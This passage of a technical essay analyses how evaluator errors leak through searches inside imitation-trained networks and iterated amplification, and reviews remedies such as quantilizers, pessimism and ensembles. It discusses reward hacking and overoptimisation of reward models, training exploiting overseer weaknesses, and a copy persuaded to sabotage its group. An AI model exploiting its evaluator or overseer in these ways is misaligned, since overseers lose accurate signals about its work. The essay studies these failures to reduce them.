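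Shah said in the discussion that a system that can reflect on its own evaluator may want to avoid the evaluator's errors. If a system can't do this, he thought it was a mistake to speak of errors without bringing in an outside standard. In the case of leakage, the overseer supplies that standard, but the subroutine can't access it when it scores a route.

The rest of the network might still learn when to give the planner's choice less weight. Suppose each mountain question in the training data has two plausible roads, and the search's choice matches the dispatcher's 60 per cent of the time. If the network gives the search's choice a probability of 99 per cent, its average loss is 1.85 nats. At 60 per cent, the loss falls to 0.67. Training for imitation alone can therefore teach a network how reliable its planner is on mountain roads.

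Learning this may not change the answer, however. At 60 per cent, the search's choice is still the more probable of the two, so a firm that prints only the most probable route will print the same one as before. To correct the route, D would need to distinguish the search's wrong choices from its right ones, and a subroutine that passes on only its winning candidate gives D no score or warning. D would have to identify the doubtful cases from the question and the route, as it did when it learned not to send a loaded van over a pass in January. It can learn to do this only if the training data contains enough such cases.

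An imitator could also copy its overseer's caution. If the dispatcher avoids roads that he doesn't know well, the imitator will learn to avoid them too. But the network may lack data about roads that the dispatcher knows well. Suppose he has driven the pass for twenty years and confidently uses it on the few days when it is the fastest road, while the network has seen only three examples of this. To match him, the network would have to use the pass just as confidently, even though it has too little data to tell those days from the others.

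## Do the errors shrink or grow over rounds of amplification and distillation?

In iterated amplification, the model that learned from one overseer helps the next one. Suppose the delivery firm expands and the dispatcher has to plan routes for a whole region. He divides the work by village, uses copies of his imitator to plan a route to each, and combines the routes into a regional plan. The dispatcher and the copies together are the amplified overseer, and the firm trains a new model on their plans.

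In this example, leakage means that the old imitator sends vans over the pass when the dispatcher alone would have chosen the valley road. If the dispatcher has too many villages to check and accepts the pass route, it becomes part of the new model's training data. The mistake is then an inherited error, which training rewards the new model for repeating.

The test for leakage compares a model with its current overseer, so it would no longer flag the pass. The firm could measure less leakage after the second round than after the first even though just as many vans took the slow road. The firm would have to compare the new model's routes with what the dispatcher would have chosen on his own, or time the drives, to find the mistake.

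Amplification can also remove errors. The dispatcher might ask one copy for a route and another how long a loaded van takes to climb the pass, notice that the answers conflict, and write down the valley road instead. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) similarly argues that a language model that writes and checks its own training problems judges its data more reliably as it improves, so fewer incorrect examples reach the next round. The same reasoning implies that a model that gets worse will let more incorrect examples through.

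### What the rules of Go correct

Christiano models the loop on AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in 2017. Like Leela, AlphaGo Zero learns one function, p, that predicts the move its tree search will choose, and another, v, that predicts who will win. Both guide the next search, so a better p makes that search stronger. In iterated amplification, a question-answering model replaces p, and many calls to that model replace the search.

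Repeated amplification and distillation lets a program benefit from a tree that is far too large to search. The program searches a small part of the tree, trains a network to imitate the result, and uses that network to evaluate the points where the next search stops. This in effect deepens the search, but it also makes each round rely on the previous network's evaluations.

In Go, the final result of a game can correct v's errors. If v rates a lost position as won and the search steers towards it, p learns to play towards it too. But the program then loses the game, v learns from the loss, and the next search is less likely to repeat the mistake.

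Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, said that this is what keeps p from departing from reality entirely. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Another commenter asked whether amplification isn't also grounded, since at some point a human answers without a model to consult. Steiner agreed that it is grounded while training data is being collected. But he replied that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, while a model that answers questions by consulting itself gets no such signal.

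There is no rule for deciding whether an essay or a business plan is right. The dispatcher's routes can be partly checked. The firm can time a drive over the pass, but imitation training doesn't use that measurement, and nobody drives the valley road the same morning for comparison.

Even in Go, game results correct only the errors that come up in play. KataGo also learned from games against itself but still misjudged the ring-shaped groups that an adversarial opponent led it to form.

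### How fast can errors multiply?

Suppose an answer needs ten sub-answers, one mistake spoils it, and mistakes are independent. If the model gets 0.1 per cent of sub-answers wrong, the overseer's answers are wrong

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0 per cent

of the time. Suppose also that distillation reproduces this rate exactly, and that the new model then supplies the sub-answers for the next round. After three rounds, each answer depends on 1,000 of the original sub-answers, and most answers are wrong.

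Christiano's term for counteracting this growth is *reliability amplification*, which means combining copies of a system that usually works into one that works more often. In his basic scheme, three copies each propose an action, discuss the proposals and vote. If the copies fail independently with probability ε, and two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the vote fails with probability

3ε² − 2ε³,

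which is about 0.0003 per cent for ε = 0.1 per cent. The table shows what happens if the overseer takes such a vote on every sub-answer.

| Round | Wrong answers without voting | Wrong answers with a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.000003% |
| 3 | 63% | practically 0 |

Combining ten sub-answers multiplies a small error rate by about ten, while voting roughly squares it. In this example, the error rate shrinks over rounds if it starts below about 3.5 per cent. Voting also stops new errors from accumulating. If each distillation added independent errors at a rate of 0.1 per cent, the total error rate would settle just above 0.1 per cent.

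Voting has worked over very long tasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution took more than a million moves. For each move, their system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

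1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99 per cent, the chance of getting a million moves right is about 36 per cent if the method requires a three-vote lead and 99 per cent if it requires a four-vote lead. The real system made no errors. But the method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If p were 40 per cent, requiring a four-vote lead would reduce the chance of a right move to 16 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded responses that showed signs of trouble, partly because errors in them might be correlated.

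### Why does a search undo the vote?

A model that fails on one attempt in a thousand at every question has the same average error rate as a model that always fails on one question in a thousand, but voting among copies reduces only the first model's errors. Voting can even increase the error rate on a question that a model usually gets wrong. If each copy independently fails 60 per cent of the time, a vote of three fails 65 per cent of the time and a vote of nine fails 73 per cent.

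Search tends to turn occasional failures into consistent ones. Suppose the proposer generates the pass road in 10 per cent of draws, and the evaluator scores it above every other route. If each copy draws one candidate, it chooses the pass 10 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among three copies reduces this to 2.8 per cent. If each copy instead searches 30 candidates, it chooses the pass 96 per cent of the time, and the vote raises this to 99.5 per cent. The copies draw their candidates independently but rank them with the same evaluator, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the pass is fast.

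Distillation can also make errors consistent. If the amplified overseer always sends vans to a certain village over the pass, every copy of the next model will learn to do the same. Voting doesn't remove these shared errors, and combining ten sub-answers then multiplies them. In the example above, errors grow from round to round if the copies share more than about a tenth of them.

Voting also becomes harder when a question has many good answers. Christiano imagines 100 equally likely answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. If copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can reduce the error rate below 1 per cent. Two of the dispatcher's copies might propose different but equally fast routes. They would then need to compare the routes, and might use the same evaluator again to do so.

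### Can the overseer search more safely?

In an online exchange, Christiano and Wei Dai discussed the related problem that reinforcement learning can find and exploit weaknesses in the overseer who judges the model's actions. Christiano thought that remedies such as keeping the model close to an imitation of the overseer were tricky but might help. He was more concerned that developers would have to fix the weaknesses anyway, because a system needs to be able to search through many actions for the one with the highest score if it is to compete with other AI systems. Iterated amplification also optimizes, because it amplifies the optimizing that individual humans do.

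Dai replied that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one run by a training process. The overseer knows the particular situation and can decide how many candidates to test and how to avoid generating ones that might trigger a flaw in the scores. A training process applies the same precautions in every situation, and its designer has to choose them in advance.

The size of the search can matter. In the earlier example with a rare blind spot, reducing the search from 10,000 candidates to 1,000 more than doubled the winner's true value. A dispatcher who knew that the evaluator was unreliable in the mountains could tell the copies to compare only a few routes there. But he has to know about the weakness, and a strong enough search will eventually find flaws he doesn't know about, so Christiano's argument still holds on this point.

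Dai was also referring to searches run by the trained model. A model might learn the overseer's precautions from his answers. But it could also give equally good answers by running a much larger search, as in the earlier comparison of three routes with 70, and so lose the protection he gets from keeping his search small. The overseer can directly control only the searches he requests, not those a copy runs internally while answering him.

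### Breaking questions into safer pieces

Christiano told Dai that he mostly hoped to solve the problem with *security amplification*, which means combining copies into a group that is harder to mislead than any one of them. *Universality and security amplification* contrasts this with reliability. If a copy of Christiano turned destructive by chance on one day in a million, a large group of copies could contain it. But if a clever argument would persuade one copy to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies would turn all ten against the group. A planner faces a more ordinary version of this problem when a question falls in the evaluator's blind spot, because every copy fails on it.

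His proposal is to break each question into pieces that are too simple to mislead anyone. He defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability of arriving at Q by a random process. Half of the time, the process picks some other question and then one of its sub-questions. "When did this happen?" can come up while answering many different questions, so it is fairly probable and therefore simple. If the simplest misleading question is more complex than the pieces, every piece is safe. Christiano thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million random questions included one that misled a careful overseer, and he would have been surprised if any did. He felt unsafe relying on the absence of such questions among 10³⁰.

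The dispatcher could apply this by asking the model how steep each stretch of the pass is and how fast a loaded van climbs at that gradient, then adding up the times. This would correct the 50-minute estimate if the model answered the small questions well but scored whole roads badly. If the model also overestimated how fast vans climb, the sum would be wrong too.

Splitting questions can also make the answers worse. Dai gave the example of translation, which a person may have learned from many sentences without being able to explain how they do it. Christiano accepted that a group will translate a sentence less well if nobody in it reads the whole sentence.

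He also said that security amplification with distillation removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. It leaves those that the learning process introduced and any limits on what the model can represent. This applies directly to leakage, because the dispatcher knew that the pass was slow and the 50-minute estimate came from learning. Even if the amplified overseer corrects it, the next distillation can introduce a different error after the overseer's checks are complete. Christiano later added that *meta-execution*, his proposed method of splitting up work so that no one looks at the whole input, can't achieve security amplification on its own.

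### What happens when models train on their own answers?

A simple calculation predicts when repeated self-training should change a model's accuracy. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a model gives the right one with probability q. If a new model learns to match the old one's answers exactly, q stays the same. If it learns to match the majority vote of three copies, q becomes 3q² − 2q³. Over five rounds of voting and retraining, a starting value of 60 per cent rises to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent, while 40 per cent falls to 35, 28, 20, 10 and 3. Voting makes the more common answer even more common, whether or not it is right.

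Experiments with plain copying are mostly consistent with this. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. The traits usually persisted or faded. When the outputs were documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one case where a trait had grown, adding two examples to the 24 that had introduced it made it nearly disappear by the sixth round.

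Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's. This growth mostly vanished when they restarted each round from the original weights. The contrast suggests that an error that one distillation passes on need not get worse unless something in the loop also selects for it, although the traits in this study are not evaluator errors.

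Majority voting is one such form of selection. In several experiments, a language model answers each question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer that wins the vote becomes more frequent and wins the next vote more easily. It also found that wrong majorities became much more common on harder questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, even if that answer is wrong.

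The results can be worse than the simple model predicts, because the network uses the same weights for every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the model's agreement with itself increased. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model trained on competition problems that it almost always got wrong. Its agreement with itself approached 100 per cent and its accuracy fell to zero.

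Changing the source of the answers can prevent the collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority-vote answers also rose briefly and then fell to zero. When the answers came from a teacher that changed more slowly than the student, their accuracy improved steadily. With a teacher that never changed, accuracy stayed at around 25 per cent, so feeding improvements back into the loop helped as long as it happened slowly.

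Other loops have improved over the few rounds researchers ran. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports that a system for reasoning about geographical images improved without human labels from 63.2 to 71.3 per cent on test questions between its first and sixth rounds, then levelled off. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) found that a model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose at first but fell from 0.372 to 0.360 in a later round. These figures average over errors of every kind, so they could improve even while a planner's errors on rare questions became entrenched.

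Rising difficulty can also make a loop look as if it is getting worse. In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a model writes problems and another learns to solve them, using majority votes as the answers. According to VentureBeat, the share of these answers that were correct, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. But the problems also got harder, so the drop doesn't show that the solver got worse at any given problem.

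*CycleDistill* (2025) gives the clearest report of an error passing from one round to the next. It describes a machine translation system that repeatedly trains on its own translations. Faulty training data in a single round could lower the system's score on chrF, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, by as much as 30 to 40 points, and later rounds compounded the damage. Accurate synthetic data in later rounds could largely repair it, but someone has to notice the fault and obtain better translations.

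Some systems include a check in the loop. *LoOPSD* (2026) describes one that searches for a group of layers that improves the model when run more than once, then trains the ordinary model to match the predictions of this slower version. It repeats both steps until validation shows no further improvement or it reaches a set number of rounds. Validation can reject a round that makes the model worse, but only if the validation set includes questions the model got worse at.

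## How can leakage be detected and reduced?

The test in the first section replaces the evaluator's scores with correct values and runs the network again. To run it on an internal planner, researchers would have to locate the evaluator and know the correct values. Easier tests exist, but they can come out positive when nothing is leaking, so each needs a control.

### Does extra computation make the answers worse?

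If a network can run for more steps than usual, researchers can measure how its imitation loss on unseen questions changes with the extra steps. If evaluator errors leak, the loss should fall while the search is finding better candidates, then rise once it starts finding ones the evaluator overrates.

The loss could also rise because the network never ran for that many steps in training, which may be why the Sokoban player did slightly worse with more than 16 extra steps. Comparing questions about the plain, where the dispatcher's imitator has good estimates, with questions about the mountains would help to separate the explanations. If the imitator gets worse by as much on the plain as in the mountains, the extra steps themselves are probably the problem.

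Alternatively, the network may have started to plan better than its overseer, as Allie did against 1100-rated players. Researchers can check this by asking whether the new answers are worse by the overseer's standard or only different.

A flat curve is weak evidence that nothing leaks, because a modest increase in search usually still misses a rare blind spot. Most language models also have a fixed number of layers, so the test would require repeating layers that ran only once per forward pass during training.

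### Are the winners more overrated than the losers?

If researchers can read the candidates and their scores, they can have the overseer rate the winner and a few losers for each question. In the earlier example with normal errors and 100 candidates, the evaluator overrates the winner by 1.77 on average and underrates the 99 losers by about 0.02, so an audit of random candidates would find almost nothing wrong with the evaluator.

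This gap shows that the search selects for errors, but as explained earlier, those errors need not do any harm. For leakage, the relevant questions are those where the search picked a candidate w that is worse than the overseer's choice h. This can happen only if

e_w − e_h > u_h − u_w,

which means that the difference in errors is larger than the difference in true value. In the village example, the evaluator overrates the pass by 25 minutes and the valley road by none, and the pass is 15 minutes slower. If the network's answer was also w, then D probably forwarded the mistake.

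Researchers should identify the winner by checking which candidate the search passes on, because the probe that reads the scores makes errors of its own. If they instead pick the candidate with the highest reading, they will tend to pick one whose score the probe read too high, and the winner will look overrated even if the evaluator is perfect.

### Does the output follow an edited score?

Researchers can also change a score inside the network. If raising a losing route's score makes the network output that route, the output depends on the score, though this doesn't show that the score was wrong. To get evidence of leakage, they would have to correct a known error, as in the original test.

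An edit can change the output just by disturbing the network. In the Sokoban experiments, random edits of similar size sometimes worked too, so they make a useful control. When the same activations both propose and score a path, as in that network, editing the score also changes the proposed path. If the output doesn't change, the evaluator may still be wrong, and D may be compensating for the error on that question.

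### Can the losses alone reveal a search?

A commenter in an online discussion of mesa-optimizers suggested a test that doesn't require looking inside the network. If the losses of ordinary models trained on some task follow a predictable distribution, a model that tries n options and keeps the best might have losses distributed like the smallest of n draws from it. For example, if ordinary losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest of ten draws falls below 0.1 about 65 per cent of the time.

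The commenter also explained that the test fails if ordinary losses follow an exponential distribution. The smallest of ten losses then follows one too, with a tenth of the mean, so a model with a search looks just like a better model without one. The signature also weakens as the search's objective departs from the training objective, so the test would work worst on a planner whose evaluator is badly wrong.

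A simpler idea from the same discussion is to compare a network's losses on easy inputs with its losses on inputs that seem to require optimization. A network that does equally well on both may have learned to search. Neither comparison can detect leakage, because neither can distinguish a search with an accurate evaluator from one with a poor evaluator. They could at most help researchers decide which networks' internals to examine.

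### Limiting selection

Most remedies for evaluator errors come from work on visible searches. The simplest is to select less strongly. In a best-of-n search, as explained earlier, a candidate is at most n times as likely to win as it is to come up in a single draw. The same factor applies to any cost that is never negative, so

expected cost of the winner ≤ n × expected cost of a random candidate.

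Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A *quantilizer* ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This makes any candidate at most 1/q times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random choice from all of them. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, picking from the top 10 per cent therefore does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as picking from all the candidates, and picking from the top 1 per cent does at most 100 times as much.

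The table starts from a proposer that generates a harmful candidate once in a million draws. Its last column assumes that answers are independent.

| Selection | Highest possible rate of harm | Chance of any harm in 10,000 answers, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Best of 10, or top 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| Best of 100, or top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Best of 1,000, or top 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

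These are worst cases, which occur when the evaluator ranks harmful candidates near the top. If it ranks them near the bottom, selection makes harm rarer.

For the same limit on cost, a quantilizer achieves a higher average score than choosing the best of n candidates. With normal errors and s = 1, a random pick from the top 1 per cent has an expected true value of 1.88, compared with 1.77 for the best of 100. The advantage is much larger when a search covers many candidates and the evaluator has a rare blind spot. In the earlier example, the best of 10,000 came from the blind spot 63 per cent of the time and had an expected true value of 1.00. Picking at random from the top 100 of the same 10,000 candidates reduces the blind spot's share to 1 per cent and raises the expected true value to about 1.87.

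The bound also applies to evaluator errors. Suppose the evaluator estimates that the proposer's routes take 60 minutes on average and that the fastest tenth take 50. Suppose also that it underestimates times by half a minute on average, counting overestimates as zero. Selecting the fastest tenth can raise that average error at most tenfold, to 5 minutes, so the chosen route actually takes at most 55 minutes on average. If the fastest hundredth have an average estimate of 46 minutes, the bound for them is 96 minutes, which is worse than the 60.5 minutes guaranteed without selection.

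How strongly to select depends on what the score leaves out. The post *when to use quantilization* shows that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee if the omitted effects can only be harmful and are small on average among ordinary candidates. If the harm has a known limit, taking the top scorer may be better. If the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only full imitation gives any guarantee. Suppose some of the dispatcher's routes are slow because the van collects medicine on the way, and the evaluator's score doesn't include this benefit. Picking from the fastest tenth could drop those routes, and the factor 1/q doesn't limit the loss. The post leaves open whether important real tasks meet the conditions that favour quantilizers.

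Repeated decisions weaken the protection, which MIRI also lists as a limitation. If an imitator picks from the top tenth of options at every junction, a particular sequence of six turns can become a million times as likely. Picking once from the top tenth of complete routes limits the increase to a factor of ten.

To apply either limit to an internal planner, a developer must change the selection step inside the network. Without that access, a developer can still limit a search over the imitator's finished answers. But the imitator then proposes the candidates, so the bound on harm is a multiple of the imitator's existing rate of harm, which includes harm from its own leaks.

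### Choosing the search strength from audited scores

Developers can also measure how much selection helps before deciding how much to use. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method called HedgeTune, which takes a sample of answers with both evaluator scores and true values, and calculates where the true value of the selected answer peaks. For best-of-n, the result is a value of n. For softer selection with exponential weights, the peak comes where

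Cov(true value, score) = 0

among the answers that the softened selection picks. While this covariance is positive, higher-scoring answers still tend to be better, so sharper selection helps.

In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the evaluator's scores wrong only for the top 5 per cent. From about n = 50 onwards, optimally softened selection gave a true reward 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n. The researchers also tested reward models trained on preference labels, a quarter of which were wrong. The method found the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but when the evaluator's scores were at odds with true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection.

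HedgeTune requires true values for high-scoring answers, and an audit that misses a blind spot will lead to too much search. A single setting for all questions is also a compromise. If mountain routes are 1 per cent of the audit, the setting with the best average result will depend almost entirely on routes on the plain.

### Correcting scores for uncertainty

Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the same candidate on top, as the statistics section explained. Shrinkage can change the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others, such as when one option's value is already known. Suppose a village has a route whose value is known to be 2, and the best of 100 new routes scores 3.5. With s = 1, the new route's expected value is only 1.75, so the imitator should keep the old route even though the new one's raw score is higher.

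*Pessimistic* evaluators subtract a penalty λσ from each score, where σ is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. The cautious Q-networks described earlier worked this way. Suppose the evaluator estimates 50 ± 15 minutes for the pass and 60 ± 2 minutes for the valley road. With λ = 1, the penalty raises these times to 65 and 62 minutes, so the search picks the valley road.

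The difficulty is telling which scores are uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. It predicts them badly on unusual answers, and its prediction error becomes the penalty. The researchers trained it on answers to school maths problems (GSM8K), then also tested it on harder competition problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

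| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on familiar questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points when the search used both the reward model and the penalty. On both unfamiliar sets, adding the reward model's scores made selection worse than using the penalty alone. However, a developer who uses only the penalty is selecting answers for how typical they are, rather than how good they are.

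Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also lacked the required format, which probably made it look unusual. The penalty might miss a wrong answer in the usual format, and it would penalize a correct but unusual one. Making the second network better at its own task didn't help, because it then predicted the activations well on unusual answers too.

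*From Curiosity to Caution* contrasts this approach with a method by Huang and others (2025), which limits how far selection can shift the answers as a whole. Their method kept accuracy from falling as n grew, but it seldom beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Why don't more evaluators always help?

An *ensemble* combines several evaluators. The search can use their average score or the lowest, or treat their disagreement as the uncertainty σ. If k evaluators each have error variance s² and the correlation between any two is ρ, the error variance of their average is

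s²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With s = 1 and independent errors, averaging five evaluators raises the expected true value of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 2.29. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five raises it only to 1.98, and adding more evaluators cannot raise it above 2.05.

Suppose one of five evaluators estimates that the pass takes 50 minutes and the other four estimate 75. The average is 70, the most cautious estimate is 75, and the disagreement is a sign that some estimates are wrong. But if all five were trained on the same records, which include few mountain roads, they may all estimate 50. Then neither the average, the most cautious estimate nor the disagreement would steer the search away from the pass. Training evaluators on different data would help more than adding copies that differ only in their random starting weights.

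Both pessimism and ensembles need access to an internal planner's scores. Several complete imitators are easier to build, and a firm could send a question to the dispatcher whenever their answers differ. This catches leaks that only some of the imitators have, but not errors they all share.

### Retraining the evaluator on what the search selects

An evaluator's training data may contain few of the candidates that its search will pick. The remedy is to run the search, have the overseer evaluate the candidates it picks, add these labels to the data and retrain. If somebody times the drive over the pass at 75 minutes, the evaluator can learn this, and the next search may pick a different overrated route. Repeating the process focuses labelling on errors that affect the choice.

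Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a version of this with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. In each of four rounds, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a judge chose the better answer to each. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then used it to train the language model. The judge was another reward model with 7 billion parameters, while the ones under test had 70 or 160 million.

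Over the rounds, the reward models matched the judge more closely and the language model exploited them less. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample. An evaluator trained only on the latest winners can presumably lose what it learned from earlier ones.

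Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting the language model from its original weights in each round was reliable, though it limited how much the model could improve. When training continued from an earlier round's model, the model often failed to recover from early exploitation. So correcting the evaluator doesn't necessarily undo what a network has already learned from it. All the labels came from a model, so these results don't show how well the method would remove errors that human judges would notice.

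For an internal planner, the direct version requires reading the winning candidates and training their scores. A developer without that access can show the overseer the imitator's own answers and add the overseer's preferred answers to the training data. This also targets the planner's mistakes, but training may then repair D or the proposer and leave the evaluator unchanged. Finding rare errors also takes a lot of labour. If a mistake affects one route in 20,000, someone must check about 60,000 routes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

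### Changing what the search looks for

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a more direct intervention, which is to find the search process inside a network, find the network's internal concept of what people want, and rewire the search to target that concept. The plan assumes that the network has a general search process that can take different targets, and that its concepts match human ones well enough to use. Wentworth argues that this would remove the problem of a network learning the wrong objective, though people would still have to choose which objective to give it.

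The search still has to score each candidate against the new target. Some of those scores will be wrong, and the search will select for the new errors as it did for the old ones. Suppose developers redirect the dispatcher's imitator from travel time to "routes the dispatcher would approve of". The network learned that concept from the same records, so the concept may be just as unreliable for mountain roads.

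The new evaluator's errors could be even worse than the old one's. Imitation training had some chance to correct the old evaluator on routes that often won, but the new one has never guided a search, so nothing has corrected its scores for the candidates a search would pick. Wentworth suggests that imitating people may be an easier target to express than human values, and an imitator already contains a prediction of what its overseer would answer. But translation models also contain such a prediction, and an exact search for the most probable translation returned an empty string for half the sentences.

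Commenters also objected that the rest of the search would remain adapted to its old goal. One noted that a network might compare only ten plans and do most of its work in generating them. Another said that if the chess engine Stockfish were redirected to keep as many pawns as possible, it could still search, but its rules of thumb for recognising winning moves would be of little use. Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal, such as using straight-line distance to guide a search through a maze.

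A proposer that still suggests ordinary delivery routes could help reduce leakage, because it would keep strange routes from reaching the new evaluator. But it would also limit how much the new target could improve the answers.

Changing the target could reduce leakage if the network holds a more accurate estimate outside its evaluator, as discussed in the section on training. Connecting the search to a correct estimate for the pass would fix the village's route. Developers would first need to check that estimate on the routes the redirected search selects, because its accuracy on ordinary routes is weak evidence of its accuracy on those.
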